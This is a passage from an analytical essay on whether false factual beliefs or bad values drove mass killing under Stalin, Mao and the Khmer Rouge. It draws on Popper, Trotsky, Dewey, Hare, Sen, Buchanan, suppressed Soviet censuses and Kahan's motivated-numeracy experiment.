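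Popper answered this argument before anyone in the debate had written it as a formula. He held that promising more happiness, or happiness for more generations, does not strengthen the case for sacrificing people now. Every generation passes away, he argued, and all have an equal right to consideration. If it is right to sacrifice this generation for the next, it should also be right to sacrifice the next for the one after, and the happy generation may never come. He added that nobody should try to balance one person's misery against another's happiness.

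Popper's point about endless sacrifice works well against a leader who keeps postponing the reward, but less well against one who sincerely expects a single terrible decade and then centuries of plenty. Against the second leader, Popper has only the claim that one person's misery cannot be traded for another's happiness. That claim is a value judgment, and Popper accepted that no argument can prove an aim right or wrong to someone who rejects it.

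Little evidence suggests that any of the leaders made such a calculation. Li Jingquan's remark that the Party had "kept the backbone" somewhat resembles one, as does the newspaper's advice to save eggs until they hatch. But if Stalin had thought that socialism justified the famine, he could have told his closest allies so, and in his surviving letters he blamed officials and peasants instead. The promised future may have mattered more as a reason to begin dangerous policies than as a reason to accept each death.

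### Whether the killing would bring the promised society

Under the formula, however much a leader values the future, he has a reason to kill only if he holds the factual belief that killing makes success more likely. If killing makes success less likely, *Δp* is negative, and the more he values the future, the worse the policy is.

The deaths did not bring about the promised society in any of the three countries. China's government had to retreat from the Great Leap, the Khmer Rouge soon lost power, and the Soviet Union industrialized but never became a society without oppression. A leader who had foreseen these results would have had no reason to accept the deaths, even if he were willing to accept any number of them for success. By the correction test, the leaders' false belief about what killing would achieve was therefore necessary to this justification.

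Correcting that belief would have been much harder than correcting Mao's belief about sparrows. Mao's mistake became clear within two years, when the insects arrived, but a leader who expects to reach his goal in fifty years can treat every failure as temporary. If a trillion lives are at stake, raising the chance of success by only 0.003 percentage points is enough to justify the deaths. Nobody could measure such a small effect, or even tell whether it was an increase or a decrease. Because he values the future so highly, his justification rests on a factual belief that almost no evidence could overturn.

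Anyone who believed communism was inevitable could not argue that killing people made it more likely, only that it made communism come sooner. Suppose that communism would save a million lives a year. A policy that killed 30 million people would have to bring it more than 30 years early to save more people than it killed. The number of generations who would eventually live under communism doesn't affect this calculation, because they would have it either way. Mao hoped to reach communism within a few years, and for someone who believed it was inevitable, only such a claim about speed could have justified the deaths.

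### Trotsky's hostages and Dewey's objection

Leon Trotsky, who had led the Red Army in the Russian civil war, defended killing for a revolutionary end more openly than Stalin did. By 1938 he was in exile in Mexico, and critics were asking whether his morality differed from Stalin's. In *Their Morals and Ours*, he took full responsibility for a 1919 decree to take army commanders' relatives hostage, which was meant to deter the commanders from treason. He claimed that the decree had led to hardly any executions. He also argued that if the revolution had been less generous from the start, it would have saved hundreds of thousands of lives. The formula requires this kind of estimate, but he offered no evidence for the number.

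In *The “amoralism” of Lenin*, Trotsky wrote as a general rule that only an end can justify a means, and that the end needs justifying too. His end was to increase people's power over nature and abolish their power over each other. He would permit whatever "really leads to the liberation of mankind".

Trotsky did not think this principle permitted everything. He rejected methods that set workers against each other or taught them to worship leaders, and he said there was no greater crime than deceiving the masses, such as by staging false trials. He used the same principle to defend taking hostages and to condemn Stalin's terror. People who accept the principle can disagree about whether a particular killing is justified, because they expect it to have different results.

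The American philosopher John Dewey led the inquiry that cleared Trotsky of Stalin's charges. In *On Their Morals and Ours*, Dewey (1938) agreed with Trotsky that only consequences can justify a means, but objected that Trotsky had not examined them. Dewey distinguished an action's actual results from the "end-in-view", the result a person has in mind when he acts. People who say that the end justifies the means often rely on the end-in-view for that justification, and then see no need to find out what their methods actually cause.

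Trotsky had written that revolutionary morality takes its rules from the class struggle, which he called the "law of all laws". Dewey replied that even if this law existed, it would not show that class struggle leads to liberation. A physician cannot work out how to cure people from a law of biology without studying what treatments do. There are also many ways to fight a class struggle, and choosing between them requires comparing their results. Dewey suggested that the course of the Soviet revolution might be easier to understand if its leaders had deduced their methods from a supposed law.

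The Marxist writer George Novack defended Trotsky in *Liberal Morality* (1965), arguing that the laws of class struggle were generalizations from centuries of evidence. He reasoned that workers know before they ask for a raise that their employer will resist, just as a lathe operator knows before he starts that a soft bit will not cut hard steel, so neither has to treat every case as a new experiment.

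Novack is right that people can rely on past experience, as a lathe operator does after seeing many bits cut steel. Centuries of strikes and revolts could show that classes fight each other, but not what would happen to the harvest when a state took over every farm, or whether police who had killed people to fill quotas would later give up their power. To learn those things, the leaders needed to watch what their own policies did.

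Dewey was a little unfair to Trotsky, who did consider consequences in one important case. Trotsky opposed assassinating individual officials, outside civil war, because he had concluded from both theory and experience that it did not work. He did not ask whether the class struggle worked, although by 1938 he had two decades of Soviet results to examine.

Dewey blamed certainty about which methods would work. He did not object to judging actions by their consequences, since he did so himself. This puts him closer to the historians who blame certainty than to those who blame values.

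### A rule against killing innocent people

A leader with an absolute rule against killing innocent people would refuse to kill them however good the promised future was and however likely it seemed. We can reverse the correction test by leaving a leader's false beliefs in place and giving him this rule. Ezhov could not then have run the terror as he did, and nobody who held the rule could have ordered the killing of children at S-21.

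The rule against killing would have prevented fewer of the famine deaths. Mao did not expect killing sparrows to starve anyone, so the rule would not have made him hesitate. The rule would have stopped the grain exports and road closures in Ukraine only if it also forbade knowingly leaving people to starve. Someone who obeys the rule can still execute people he wrongly believes to be guilty.

Someone who cares only about consequences may have a reason to follow the rule against killing for a promised future, even if it sometimes leads to more deaths than it prevents. Leaders are bad at judging when killing will help. In an invented example, 100 leaders each conclude that killing would raise the chance of success by 5 percentage points. One is right, but for each of the other 99, killing would lower the chance by 0.1 points. If all of them killed, the average change would be (5 − 9.9) ÷ 100,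 or about −0.05 points. A leader who cannot tell whether he is the one who is right should therefore refuse to kill, and a larger promised benefit gives him a stronger reason to refuse. The example depends on the numbers chosen, but the record of the three governments suggests that failure is much more common than success.

Steven Lukes, a political theorist, thinks Marxism made such a rule hard to accept. He raised the problem in *Can a Marxist Believe in Human Rights?* (Lukes 1981) and developed it in a book. According to the essay *Who is this man who is distinct from this citizen?*, Lukes argues that Marx treated human rights only as expressions of the selfishness of capitalist society. Marx therefore underestimated how dangerous unchecked political power is, and how much individual rights protect people from it.

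According to Kate Soper's review of *Marxism and Morality*, Lukes argues that Marx condemned the morality of *Recht*, a German word that covers both law and rights, and approved of a morality of human emancipation. On this view, rights help to keep a divided and selfish society stable, and people who are truly free will not need them. Lukes replies, in Soper's account, that a society with no need for rights is inconceivable, because people will come into conflict and need rules to settle their conflicts, however saintly they become.

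A revolutionary who thinks rights will soon be unnecessary has little reason to respect them in the meantime, when his government has many opponents and few limits on its power. Rights would have helped even well-meaning rulers during this period. Fair trials would have exposed many of the false accusations of 1937, so the lack of rights made factual errors deadlier and deliberate killing easier.

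Some writers more sympathetic to socialism agree with part of this criticism. Bertram (2009), in *Consequentialism and communism*, quotes Fred Halliday's judgment that socialism's greatest failure was its lack of an ethics of individual rights, especially for people outside the revolutionary elite. But *Who is this man who is distinct from this citizen?* finds four serious problems with Lukes's reading of Marx and concludes that nothing in Marx's thought should discourage socialists from demanding rights.

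That defence of Marx may well be correct, but Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot could still have used him to dismiss rights. A better objection is that Stalin's successors kept the official doctrine but did not repeat the famine or the terror. Marxism did not make mass killing inevitable, though it may have removed an obstacle to it.

### Hare's fanatic

According to the profile *Richard M Hare*, the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare held that moral judgments are recommendations, not factual statements. He still thought people could reason about their moral differences, even with those who held terrible values.

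According to Coetzee's 1992 thesis on Hare's work, Hare's method in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) depends on two features of moral judgments. They are prescriptive, meaning that someone who sincerely thinks an action ought to happen must want it to happen. They are also universalizable, meaning that a judgment about one case applies to every case that is relevantly the same, whoever is involved.

Suppose an official thinks the state ought to let kulaks starve. Because his judgment is universalizable, it also applies to an imaginary case in which he is a kulak himself, with a kulak's hunger and wish to live. Because the judgment is also prescriptive, he must want the state to let him starve in that case. If he imagines the case fully and finds that he cannot want this, he has to give up the judgment.

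Hare recognized that some people, whom he called fanatics, would say that they too ought to die if they belonged to the condemned group. Such a person puts his ideal above everyone's interests, including his own, so Hare cannot show that he is inconsistent. A newspaper report of a 1966 lecture, *Ideas Endangering Peace*, records Hare as saying that no argument could change a real fanatic's mind, but that there were too few of them to worry about. He said that "fanatics of a sort", such as Nazis, racists and Stalinists, were common, and that whole nations sometimes adopted their policies.

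Hare thought real fanatics were rare because very few people would still care more about an ideal than about their own lives if they clearly imagined being the victim. He thought most supporters of a murderous policy have never imagined this or have false beliefs about the people the policy harms, so facts and imagination should be able to change their minds.

Some of the evidence supports Hare. Liu Shaoqi spoke more openly about China's famine after visiting his home village, and Stalin sent grain to Sholokhov's district after reading his letter, though he did not change his general policy. Duch is a harder case because he did not lack facts about his prisoners, though he may never have tried to imagine himself in their place.

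Clear cases of Hare's real fanatic are hard to find. Trotsky wrote of his fellow revolutionaries that "many will drown" before they reach the other shore, and he dedicated the essay to his son, who had died while Trotsky was writing it. He seems to have been ready to suffer for the cause, but that does not show he would pass Hare's test, which is whether he would have accepted the hostage decree if he were a commander's wife who thought the revolution was a crime. Confessions of treason extracted from old Communists by torture cannot show that they accepted their own deaths for the Party.

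Even if Hare was right that real fanatics are rare, his argument would not have worked on several kinds of people who took part in the killing. Some made no moral judgment. A provincial leader who takes too much grain to win promotion need not think that anyone ought to starve, so he has no judgment to apply to himself. Others would not have listened. According to the newspaper, Hare expected his argument to work on someone "prepared to think", but Popper pointed out that no argument can make people listen to arguments.

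Hare's method also might not stop a sincere believer in the formula. Coetzee notes that Hare expected the method to lead to utilitarian conclusions, which give equal weight to everyone's interests. A leader who follows it must imagine being each of the 30 million people his policy will kill and each of the people who will benefit from the promised society. If he expects a billion beneficiaries, he may conclude that he ought to go ahead. He is not a fanatic in Hare's sense, because he has weighed his victims' interests equally. To stop him, someone would have to convince him that the society will not come, or that he must not kill innocent people even to achieve it.

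### If moral views can be false

In Hare's view, a leader who thinks peasants' lives matter very little has not got a fact wrong. Moral realists disagree, because they hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. One such claim might be that a peasant's life matters as much as a factory worker's. If they are right, a leader who denies this is mistaken, just as Mao was mistaken about sparrows, and all the deaths caused by bad values were also caused by errors.

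False beliefs are easier to correct than bad values because events can show that they are wrong. Mao could see insects spreading after the sparrows were killed. But a ruler who gives too little weight to peasants' lives can export their grain, buy machines and get the result he expected. He will count the peasants' deaths as evidence against his policy only if he already thinks their lives matter.

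Greater intelligence might sometimes help a person who justifies killing by the future it is meant to bring. He might notice that he condemns his enemies for killing hostages and takes hostages himself. He might also see that a prejudice depends on a false belief about the people he despises, which is part of the philosopher John Harris's case for improving morals through better reasoning. But a person's values can be consistent and still wrong. If he believes that only the future society counts, better reasoning will help him see more clearly how small a chance of success is enough, on that premise, to justify killing.

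A perpetrator might also see the moral truth and ignore it. When Ezhov told his officers that ten innocent people should suffer rather than one spy escape, he already knew that the ten had done nothing wrong.

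## Why the errors were not corrected sooner

A false belief about farming kills more people the longer a government acts on it. Such an error could last even after someone had pointed it out. Zhu Xi, for example, had questioned the killing of sparrows years before the insects came. Sometimes nobody knew better. At other times the state silenced the people who did, or the leader heard them and dismissed what they said. More knowledge would have corrected the error in the first case, but in the other two the government could already have got better information from its critics.

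### What nobody knew

When Stalin began forcing peasants into collective farms in late 1929, no large country had tried it, and some early results looked encouraging. In a speech that December, *Concerning Questions of Agrarian Policy in the U.S.S.R.*, Stalin (1929) reported that peasants in the Khoper area had pooled their simple tools and increased the area they sowed by 30 to 50 per cent. He took this as proof that large farms were superior. But the figures didn't measure the harvest, and the farms were only just forming.

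Stalin predicted that Soviet peasants would join collective farms easily. Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, had advised socialists to give small farmers plenty of time to decide. Stalin argued that this caution suited the West, where peasants owned their land. The Soviet state had nationalized the land, so he thought its peasants would not cling to their plots.

Nobody could have proved Stalin wrong in December 1929, but within months he had evidence that he was. In March 1930 he blamed local officials for using too much force and let peasants leave the collective farms. By the summer, the share of households in them had fallen from more than half to less than a quarter. Ignorance may excuse his prediction, but it cannot excuse the later renewed pressure on peasants to join, because by then he had seen how many left when they could.

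### The agrarian economists and Vavilov

Soviet economists argued through the 1920s about how to plan. Supporters of the "genetic" approach started from what farms and factories were producing and worked out how fast output could grow. Their "teleological" opponents chose the targets first and reorganized the economy to meet them. In March 1928 Rykov, then head of the Soviet government, was still defending the genetic approach in *Questions of Soviet Economy* (1928).

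Nikolai Kondratiev, who ran an economic research institute in Moscow, also argued that industry could not grow faster than farming could support. He distrusted precise targets for future years that nobody could forecast. The later collapse in farm output showed he was right on both points.

Alexander Chayanov studied how peasant families decide how much to work. A family farm pays no wages, so its members keep working until a little more produce is no longer worth the extra drudgery. They can therefore survive on returns that would bankrupt a business, which helps explain why small farms had not disappeared. Chayanov also calculated that different tasks suit farms of different sizes. He wanted cooperatives to share machines and sell produce, while families kept looking after their own animals. This was good advice, since peasants slaughtered their livestock rather than hand it over.

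In his December speech, Stalin complained that the press still printed the "anti-scientific" theories of economists "like Chayanov" but did not explain what Chayanov had got wrong. He dismissed another rival theory on the grounds that its purpose was "objectively" to arm the kulaks against the collective farms, by which he meant regardless of what the economists intended.

The police arrested Kondratiev and Chayanov in 1930 and accused them of leading a "Toiling Peasants' Party", which the police had invented. That August, before any court had heard the case, Stalin wrote to Molotov that Kondratiev should be shot. Kondratiev went to prison and Chayanov into exile in Kazakhstan, so neither could comment publicly on the harvest of 1932. The NKVD shot Chayanov in 1937 and Kondratiev in 1938.

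Nikolai Vavilov, the Soviet Union's leading geneticist, collected seeds from around the world to help breeders develop hardier crops. He defended genetics against Lysenko, although he had earlier praised Lysenko's work on chilling seed. The police arrested him in 1940, and he died in a Saratov prison in 1943, weakened by hunger. His arrest came too late to affect the Soviet famine, but it helped Lysenko dominate Soviet biology. Chinese agronomists who turned to the Soviet Union for advice in the 1950s encountered Lysenko's biology.

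### The census of 1937

Stalin told a Party congress in January 1934 that the Soviet population had reached 168 million. *The Failure of Demographic Statistics* (Tolts, 2001) reports that state statisticians had estimated 160.5 million and found that the population had fallen during 1933. Mikhail Kurman, who worked in the statistical office, recalled that Stalin had added about eight million himself. Stalin told the head of the office, when they discussed the number, that he himself knew which figure to give.

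In January 1937 census takers counted 162 million people. Ivan Kraval', who by then ran the census office, sent the result to Stalin and Molotov. In *Report on the Census* (Kraval' 1937), he explained that the running population total was far too high because officials had registered births and deaths badly. Planners had used that total for years, so the error was partly due to real ignorance. Kraval' also tried to present the result as a success by noting that the population was growing faster than England's or Germany's.

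Kraval' reported an accurate count, but he explained the low numbers in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and other farming regions without mentioning the famine. He noted that the state had deported many kulaks from these regions and that kulaks there had fiercely resisted collectivization, an explanation that followed the official theory of enemies.

Von Geldern's *The Lost Census* records that official projections had put the Soviet population at 186.4 million. The 1937 census counted far fewer people, and a shortfall that large was hard to explain without mass death. The government kept the census secret. During the Great Terror, it executed three successive heads of the statistical office and arrested many of their colleagues.

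A second census followed in 1939. The statisticians gave Stalin a preliminary population figure of 167.3 million on 10 February, according to *Censuses on the brink of the War*. A month later he announced 170 million, and the official result was 170.6 million. *Time* reported that the missing census and the "disappearance" of the men who prepared it had already raised doubts abroad about Soviet strength.

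The 1937 census came too late to save the people who died in 1933, but the fate of its statisticians is good evidence about Stalin's motives. If Kurman remembered correctly, Stalin knew the statistical office's lower estimate when he announced a population of 168 million, so sincere belief in that figure was not why he suppressed the census.

### China's critics in 1957

In February 1957 Mao gave a speech encouraging people to criticize the Party's mistakes. That spring professors, students and members of China's small non-communist parties did so, often objecting that the Party decided everything. In June the Party turned on them. The editor's notes in *Let a Hundred Flowers Bloom* (2024), an annotated edition of the speech, describe meetings in organizations of every kind to denounce "Rightists". Most of the accused confessed to political sins, and colleagues and often relatives joined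 in the attacks. The Party labelled about 550,000 people rightists in this Anti-Rightist campaign. Many lost their jobs or went to labour camps. The Party formally removed the label from roughly 300,000 of them between 1959 and 1964, but the verdicts stood and the stigma lasted. The Party did not start withdrawing the verdicts until 1978, but it eventually withdrew nearly all of them.

Zhang Bojun, a minister and the leader of one of the small parties, had complained that the government presented its plans as finished products, and he wanted other bodies to help draft them. The Party made him one of the campaign's main targets and removed him as minister. The following January, Mao (1958), in *Talks At The Nanning Conference*, told officials that he was "quite sympathetic" to Zhang's complaint. Mao also disliked being asked to approve finished plans. He still rejected Zhang's proposal because,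 he said, Zhang wanted a "bourgeois" planning council and the Party's was proletarian.

The campaign ended just as the Great Leap was beginning, and an earlier episode suggests that the loss of critics may have made the Leap's errors harder to correct. Floods damaged the 1954 harvest, but the state bought 3.5 million tonnes more grain than before. Mao (1956), in *On the Ten Major Relationships*, recalled that almost everyone was talking about grain the next spring and that complaints came from inside and outside the Party. He thought some people had exaggerated to attack the Party, but he admitted that officials had misjudged the situation. In 1955 the state bought 3.5 million tonnes less.

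The 1959 harvest failed far more badly, so the two years are not closely comparable. Still, public complaint had earlier corrected a mistake about grain within a year, even though Mao suspected some of the people complaining, but by 1959 they had good reason to keep quiet.

### How a theory survives bad harvests

Stalin could ignore his critics without silencing them. In February 1929 Nikolai Bukharin, Rykov and Mikhail Tomsky, all members of the Politburo, accused the Party of "military-feudal exploitation of the peasantry". In a speech that April, Stalin (1929) repeated the charge in full, called it slander, and asked whether the three would take it back. He understood the charge, since he had told the Central Committee the previous summer that peasants were paying something like a tribute to fund industry. He and his critics disagreed less about what the state was taking than about how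 much it could and should take.

The leaders could also take bad news seriously without learning from it. Stalin taught that enemies fight harder as socialism advances, so leaders could interpret trouble on the farms as a sign of progress.

Suppose that a leader is 80 per cent sure that collective farms raise harvests. He expects the harvest to fail one year in ten if he is right, and six years in ten if he is wrong. After one failure, he should be only 40 per cent sure:

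*(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.4*

After a second failure, he should be 10 per cent sure that the farms work. But suppose he also believes that saboteurs will ruin the harvest six years in ten even if the farms work. He then expects failure equally often whether he is right or wrong, so he learns nothing from bad harvests and stays 80 per cent sure. If he thinks that working farms attract more sabotage, and expects their harvests to fail seven years in ten, he becomes slightly more confident after each bad harvest.

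If a bad harvest makes a leader more confident in a belief, a good harvest must make him less confident, since both cannot support the same belief. Better reasoning can expose this mistake, which Stalin made when he cited the Khoper farms as proof of success and later treated shortages as proof of sabotage. But a leader can consistently believe that failure is equally likely whether his policy is flawed or saboteurs are undermining it. Harvests will then not change his mind, and he needs separate evidence about whether the saboteurs exist. In the Soviet Union, that evidence came from police who could get into trouble for finding none.

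### What one regime learned from another

Mao understood the main Soviet mistake before he made his own. In a 1956 speech he said that the Soviet Union's measures "squeeze the peasants very hard" and had discouraged them from producing. "You want the hen to lay more eggs and yet you don't feed it," he complained. He wanted China to invest more in farming and light industry, and argued that this would make heavy industry grow faster.

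In the introduction to a Swedish edition, *Om de tio viktiga förhållandena* (Mao 1956), the editor points out that the official text was revised and may differ considerably from what Mao said. Editors who knew about the famine may have changed it to make him seem more foresighted. But his warning the next year against repeating Stalin's grain policy suggests that the criticism was real.

Mao had learned from the Soviet Union not to take too much from the peasants, but he could apply that lesson only if he knew how much food they had left. In 1958 he believed that the harvest had roughly doubled, so he could take much more grain without thinking that he was squeezing anyone. He had also argued, on practical grounds, that treating peasants well would benefit industry. That argument lost its force when he thought he could have both rapid industrialization and plenty of food.

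Cambodia's leaders had two famines to learn from. Zhou Enlai, China's premier, is often said to have told them not to repeat the Great Leap. The story comes from Norodom Sihanouk, Cambodia's former king and the Khmer Rouge's figurehead. In his memoir *War and Hope*, published after the regime fell, Sihanouk wrote that the dying Zhou advised Khieu Samphan and Ieng Thirith to go slowly and avoid the Leap's bad example, and that they responded with a disbelieving and superior smile.

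The date is plausible, since Jeldres (2012), who served in Sihanouk's private secretariat, places Sihanouk's last meeting with Zhou in August 1975. *The Chinese Communist Party's Relationship with the Khmer Rouge in the 1970s* (Wang 2018) reports that Zhou had also told the American diplomat Henry Kissinger in 1973 that Cambodia could not become "completely red" yet, but Zhou had diplomatic reasons for saying that to an American. Sihanouk was fond of Zhou and had good reason to hate the Khmer Rouge, who had killed several of his children. Zhou probably did advise caution, but the evidence for his words comes only from Sihanouk's memory.

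Other reported sayings from that summer are even less reliable. According to a caption published in 1979 and reproduced in COTCA's *Mao Zedong with Pol Pot and Ieng Sary*, Mao congratulated the two men with the words "In one go, no more classes!" The full *Conversation Record of Chairman Mao Zedong’s Meeting with Pol Pot* (1975) contains no such line.

Mao encouraged Pol Pot at that meeting, telling him "We approve of what you do" and that China was not qualified to criticize. He also advised him not to copy China completely, but he mentioned neither the Great Leap nor the famine. He listed Peng Dehuai, whom he had dismissed at Lushan for criticizing the Leap, among the men who had wanted capitalism.

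In March 1975 Ji Dengkui, another senior Chinese leader, told Ieng Sary, one of Pol Pot's closest associates, that he hoped the Khmer Rouge would not do what the Chinese had done after entering the cities. Ji was explaining Mao's recent complaint that China still had unequal wages and too much capitalism, so his remark was not a warning against extremism. Zhu Liang, an official in the Party's international department, later cited it as one of the ways China had pushed the Khmer Rouge to extremes.

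Wang found that the Chinese officials who managed relations with the Khmer Rouge made no formal criticism of its policies between 1970 and 1978, though many of them had lived through the Great Leap. Mao admired the Cambodian revolution, so criticizing it meant criticizing him, and the officials had seen moderates punished. Their department's first director had lost his position in 1962 for proposing less foreign aid and calmer diplomacy. By silencing its own critics, China had made it unlikely that anyone would pass on what they knew. The first critical telegram that Wang found from the embassy's staff is dated 7 January 1979, the day Phnom Penh fell.

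Pol Pot may not have listened anyway, because he seems to have regarded the disasters under Stalin and Mao as models. The historian Steve Heder told The Phnom Penh Post that Pol Pot was "enamored of the Great Leap Forward" and saw himself as reviving Stalin's tradition.

### Sen on free newspapers and elections

The economist Amartya Sen argued that no major famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a fairly free press. Newspaper reports alert a government that people are starving. Elections and opposition parties give its leaders a reason to act, because voters can remove them. Sen contrasted China with India, which was also very poor but had no famine on the scale of China's after it became independent in 1947. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed two to three million people under British rulers whom Bengalis could not vote out.

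Sen quoted a 1962 speech in which Mao admitted that without democracy leaders cannot know what is happening below them. Sen noticed that Mao praised democracy only as a source of information and left out the need to give leaders a motive. The difference matters for the dispute over error and values because free newspapers might have corrected what Mao believed about the harvest, while elections could have forced even a leader who cared nothing for peasants to feed them, provided that peasants could vote.

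The main qualification, which Sen made himself, is that democracies are good at preventing sudden famines but can tolerate hunger and disease that kill people steadily. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze compared India's death rate of 12 per 1,000 with China's rate of 7. In a population of 781 million, the difference meant about 3.9 million extra deaths a year. India therefore had as many extra deaths every eight years as China had in its famine. Editors and opposition politicians can make a scandal of starvation in one district, but they find it much harder to do so when children die a few at a time in every district.

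Elections protect an unpopular minority only if other voters care what happens to it or parties need its votes. Free elections would probably have restrained Stalin's treatment of peasants, who were most of the population, but might have done less to protect Poles or supposed spies.

### Buchanan on institutions and conscience

Sen's argument depends on voters who object when they learn that people are starving. The philosopher Allen Buchanan asks why decent people sometimes do not object. He argues in *Philosophy and Public Policy* (2009) that false factual beliefs can lead people to do wrong without changing their moral principles. People rely on teachers, newspapers, officials and others for most of what they know. If these sources tell them that a group is dangerous, their loyalty and their wish to protect their neighbours can turn them against innocent people.

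Lev Kopelev's memoirs fit this account well. As a young communist, Kopelev helped to search Ukrainian villages for grain during the famine. He recalled seeing people starve and telling himself not to give in to pity, because he believed the peasants were hiding bread that workers needed. He wrote this decades later, when he was ashamed of what he had done, and may have made his motives sound purer than they were. But as he tells it, he already believed that it was wrong to starve the innocent, and he needed to be told that the peasants had no grain left.

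Buchanan concludes that philosophers should spend less effort on stating correct moral principles and more on studying how people and institutions form beliefs. His argument explains followers like Kopelev, who got his picture of the peasants from the newspapers, better than it explains leaders like Stalin, who decided what the newspapers could print.

Buchanan allows that people misled by an ideology may have a firm grasp of justice and a real commitment to it. *Knowing what justice means and being committed to it*, a reply to Buchanan, questions how firm that grasp or how sincere that commitment can be in someone who is blind to injustice. Kopelev saw swollen children, and if he had cared about them more, he might have checked the official explanation more carefully.

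### Which came first, bad values or false beliefs about critics?

If the leaders silenced people because of their values, those values were also responsible for the errors that went uncorrected as a result. The census is the best evidence for this. Stalin had an estimate close to the truth but replaced it because he wanted a higher number, then had census officials killed when their count contradicted him. Similarly, in his quarrel with Bukharin, he knew that the peasants were paying for industry and wanted them to keep paying. On this view, a ruler who puts his programme and reputation above other people's lives makes disagreement dangerous, so his subordinates stop telling him the truth and he ends up believing falsehoods he could easily have checked.

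The opposite case begins with the theory that a person's opinions express the interests of his class. Anyone who believes this will see a critic of collective farms as an agent of the kulaks rather than a source of useful information. Stalin wrote about the invented peasant party in private letters as though it existed. Mao agreed with Zhang Bojun's complaint about planning but still could not treat him as an adviser. Even a kind ruler might arrest economists if he mistakenly thought they were helping people who meant to starve the cities. This would be a factual error, which a fair trial might correct.

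Sincere distrust of critics does not easily explain the census, because Stalin did not need to trust Kraval' to know that his own figure was invented. The other cases are less clear. Mao accepted the scientists' report on sparrows but rejected Peng's letter. He could have done this to protect his authority, or because he sincerely suspected rivals but not biologists. His values probably mattered even where his suspicions were sincere, because he could have tried Zhang's proposal or weighed some of the grain without trusting any of his critics.

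Punishing critics can also make a leader's false belief that most doubters are enemies look true. Suppose that 100 officials doubt a policy, of whom 90 are loyal and 10 are hostile. If all of them can speak safely, one critic in ten is an enemy. Once criticism becomes dangerous, perhaps only 5 of the loyal officials speak up, along with 8 of the hostile ones, who have less to lose. The leader now hears from 13 critics, 8 of whom are enemies. He has more reason to suspect critics, although no official has changed his mind about the policy or the government. He would have to stop punishing critics before he could learn that most of the doubters were loyal.

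## Whether more intelligent people hold fewer such errors

Many of the people who made or defended these errors were far better educated than their victims. Khieu Samphan, the Khmer Rouge's head of state from 1976, earned a doctorate in economics in Paris in 1959. In his thesis he argued that trade with richer countries was holding back Cambodian industry, and that the state should control this trade and encourage landowners and merchants to invest in production. He later served a government that emptied the towns and abolished money, neither of which he had proposed in his thesis.

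Hou Yuon, a peasant's son, had earned his own doctorate in Paris a few years earlier, with a thesis on Cambodia's peasants and how to modernize their farming. He joined the same movement but repeatedly clashed with its other leaders over policy, and he reportedly objected to emptying the towns. He disappeared after the Khmer Rouge took power, and accounts of his death differ.

The two men had studied similar subjects in the same city, but Hou Yuon objected to the policy while the other stayed in office. Pol Pot, who outranked them both, had gone to Paris to study radio electronics, failed his examinations and come home without a degree. Duch, who ran the S-21 prison, had taught mathematics. Hou Yuon's training may have helped him see what was wrong with the policy, but it gave him no power to change it.

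### Test scores at Nuremberg and doctorates at Wannsee

American psychologists gave 21 leading Nazis awaiting judgment at Nuremberg a German version of the Wechsler-Bellevue, a standard intelligence test of the time. Nobody gave Pol Pot or Stalin such a test. The Nazis' average score was 128, according to The Vintage News (2016), a level only about 2 per cent of people reach. The scores listed by History Room (2021) run from 106 for Julius Streicher, who published an antisemitic newspaper, to 143 for Hjalmar Schacht, a former head of the central bank. The tribunal acquitted Schacht, but Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who governed the occupied Netherlands while the Nazis deported tens of thousands of Jews from there, scored 141.

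The officials who met at Wannsee in January 1942 to organize the murder of Europe's Jews were also well educated. *The Participants*, a book about the men at the conference, reports that ten of the fifteen had been to university and eight had doctorates. It adds that doctorates in law and philosophy were considerably easier to get in the 1920s than they are now. Nine of the fifteen were lawyers, according to *Friedrich Wilhelm Kritzinger, 1936*, by the House of the Wannsee Conference, the memorial at the site.

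These lists show that highly intelligent people and people with doctorates can take part in mass murder. They do not show whether intelligence or a doctorate makes taking part less likely, because they leave out everyone who refused or was never asked. Suppose a country has 5,000 senior officials, 4,000 with doctorates and 1,000 without. Forty of those with doctorates help to organize a massacre, and so do 35 of those without. People with doctorates then make up 40 of the 75 perpetrators, the same proportion as at Wannsee, even though they were less than a third as likely as the others to take part.

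Governments of every kind also tend to pick clever and educated people for senior posts. An average IQ of 128 among Nazi ministers and commanders would be informative only if we knew the average for their counterparts in other governments. To learn how intelligence affects beliefs, we need experiments on ordinary people.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

The best-known experiment tested whether people who are good with numbers use that skill fairly when the numbers concern politics. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability to reason with quantities. They then showed each person a small table of results and asked what it meant. For some people, the table described a trial of a skin cream:

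| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

People who used the cream were less likely to get better than people who did not. Of the 298 who used it, 223 got better, or 75 per cent, compared with 107 of the 128 who did not use it, or 84 per cent. Most people look at the 223 and conclude that the cream works. The psychologists chose the numbers so that both of the usual shortcuts would give this wrong answer. One is to compare the 223 users who got better with the 75 who did not, and the other is to compare the 223 with the 107 non-users who got better.

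Other people saw the same numbers labelled as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The rows now stood for cities with and without the ban, and the columns for cities where crime had fallen or risen. Kahan and colleagues could swap the column headings to make the correct answer please either liberals, who mostly favour gun control, or conservatives, who mostly oppose it.

Fifty-nine per cent of people got the problem wrong. In the skin-cream version, numeracy helped, and 75 per cent of the most numerate tenth answered correctly. In the gun version, only 57 per cent of that group did. Numerate people did much better than others when the correct answer suited their politics, but hardly better when it did not. Among people who had answered seven of the nine numeracy questions correctly, those who liked the right answer were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those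 who disliked it. The gap was 25 points among people who had answered three correctly.

Kahan and colleagues think numerate people chose when to use their skill. Suppose a quick reading of the table suggests that the ban increased crime. A conservative likes this answer and stops there. A numerate liberal dislikes it, works out the percentages and finds that the ban reduced crime. A less numerate liberal dislikes it too but can't find the correct answer. On this account, numerate people lose most of their usual advantage when the data are unwelcome, because they have no reason to check a quick answer they like, but they don't make more mistakes than other people do.

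The psychologists add that this behaviour can make sense for the individual. One citizen's opinion about guns has almost no effect on the law, so being wrong does him no harm, but he may lose his friends' trust if he disagrees with them. If this explains the bias, it should apply differently to people of different rank. Mao's belief about the harvest decided how much grain China would have, so he had a great deal to lose by being wrong. A county official who doubted the harvest figures could not change national policy and might lose his post, so he was much more like the citizen.

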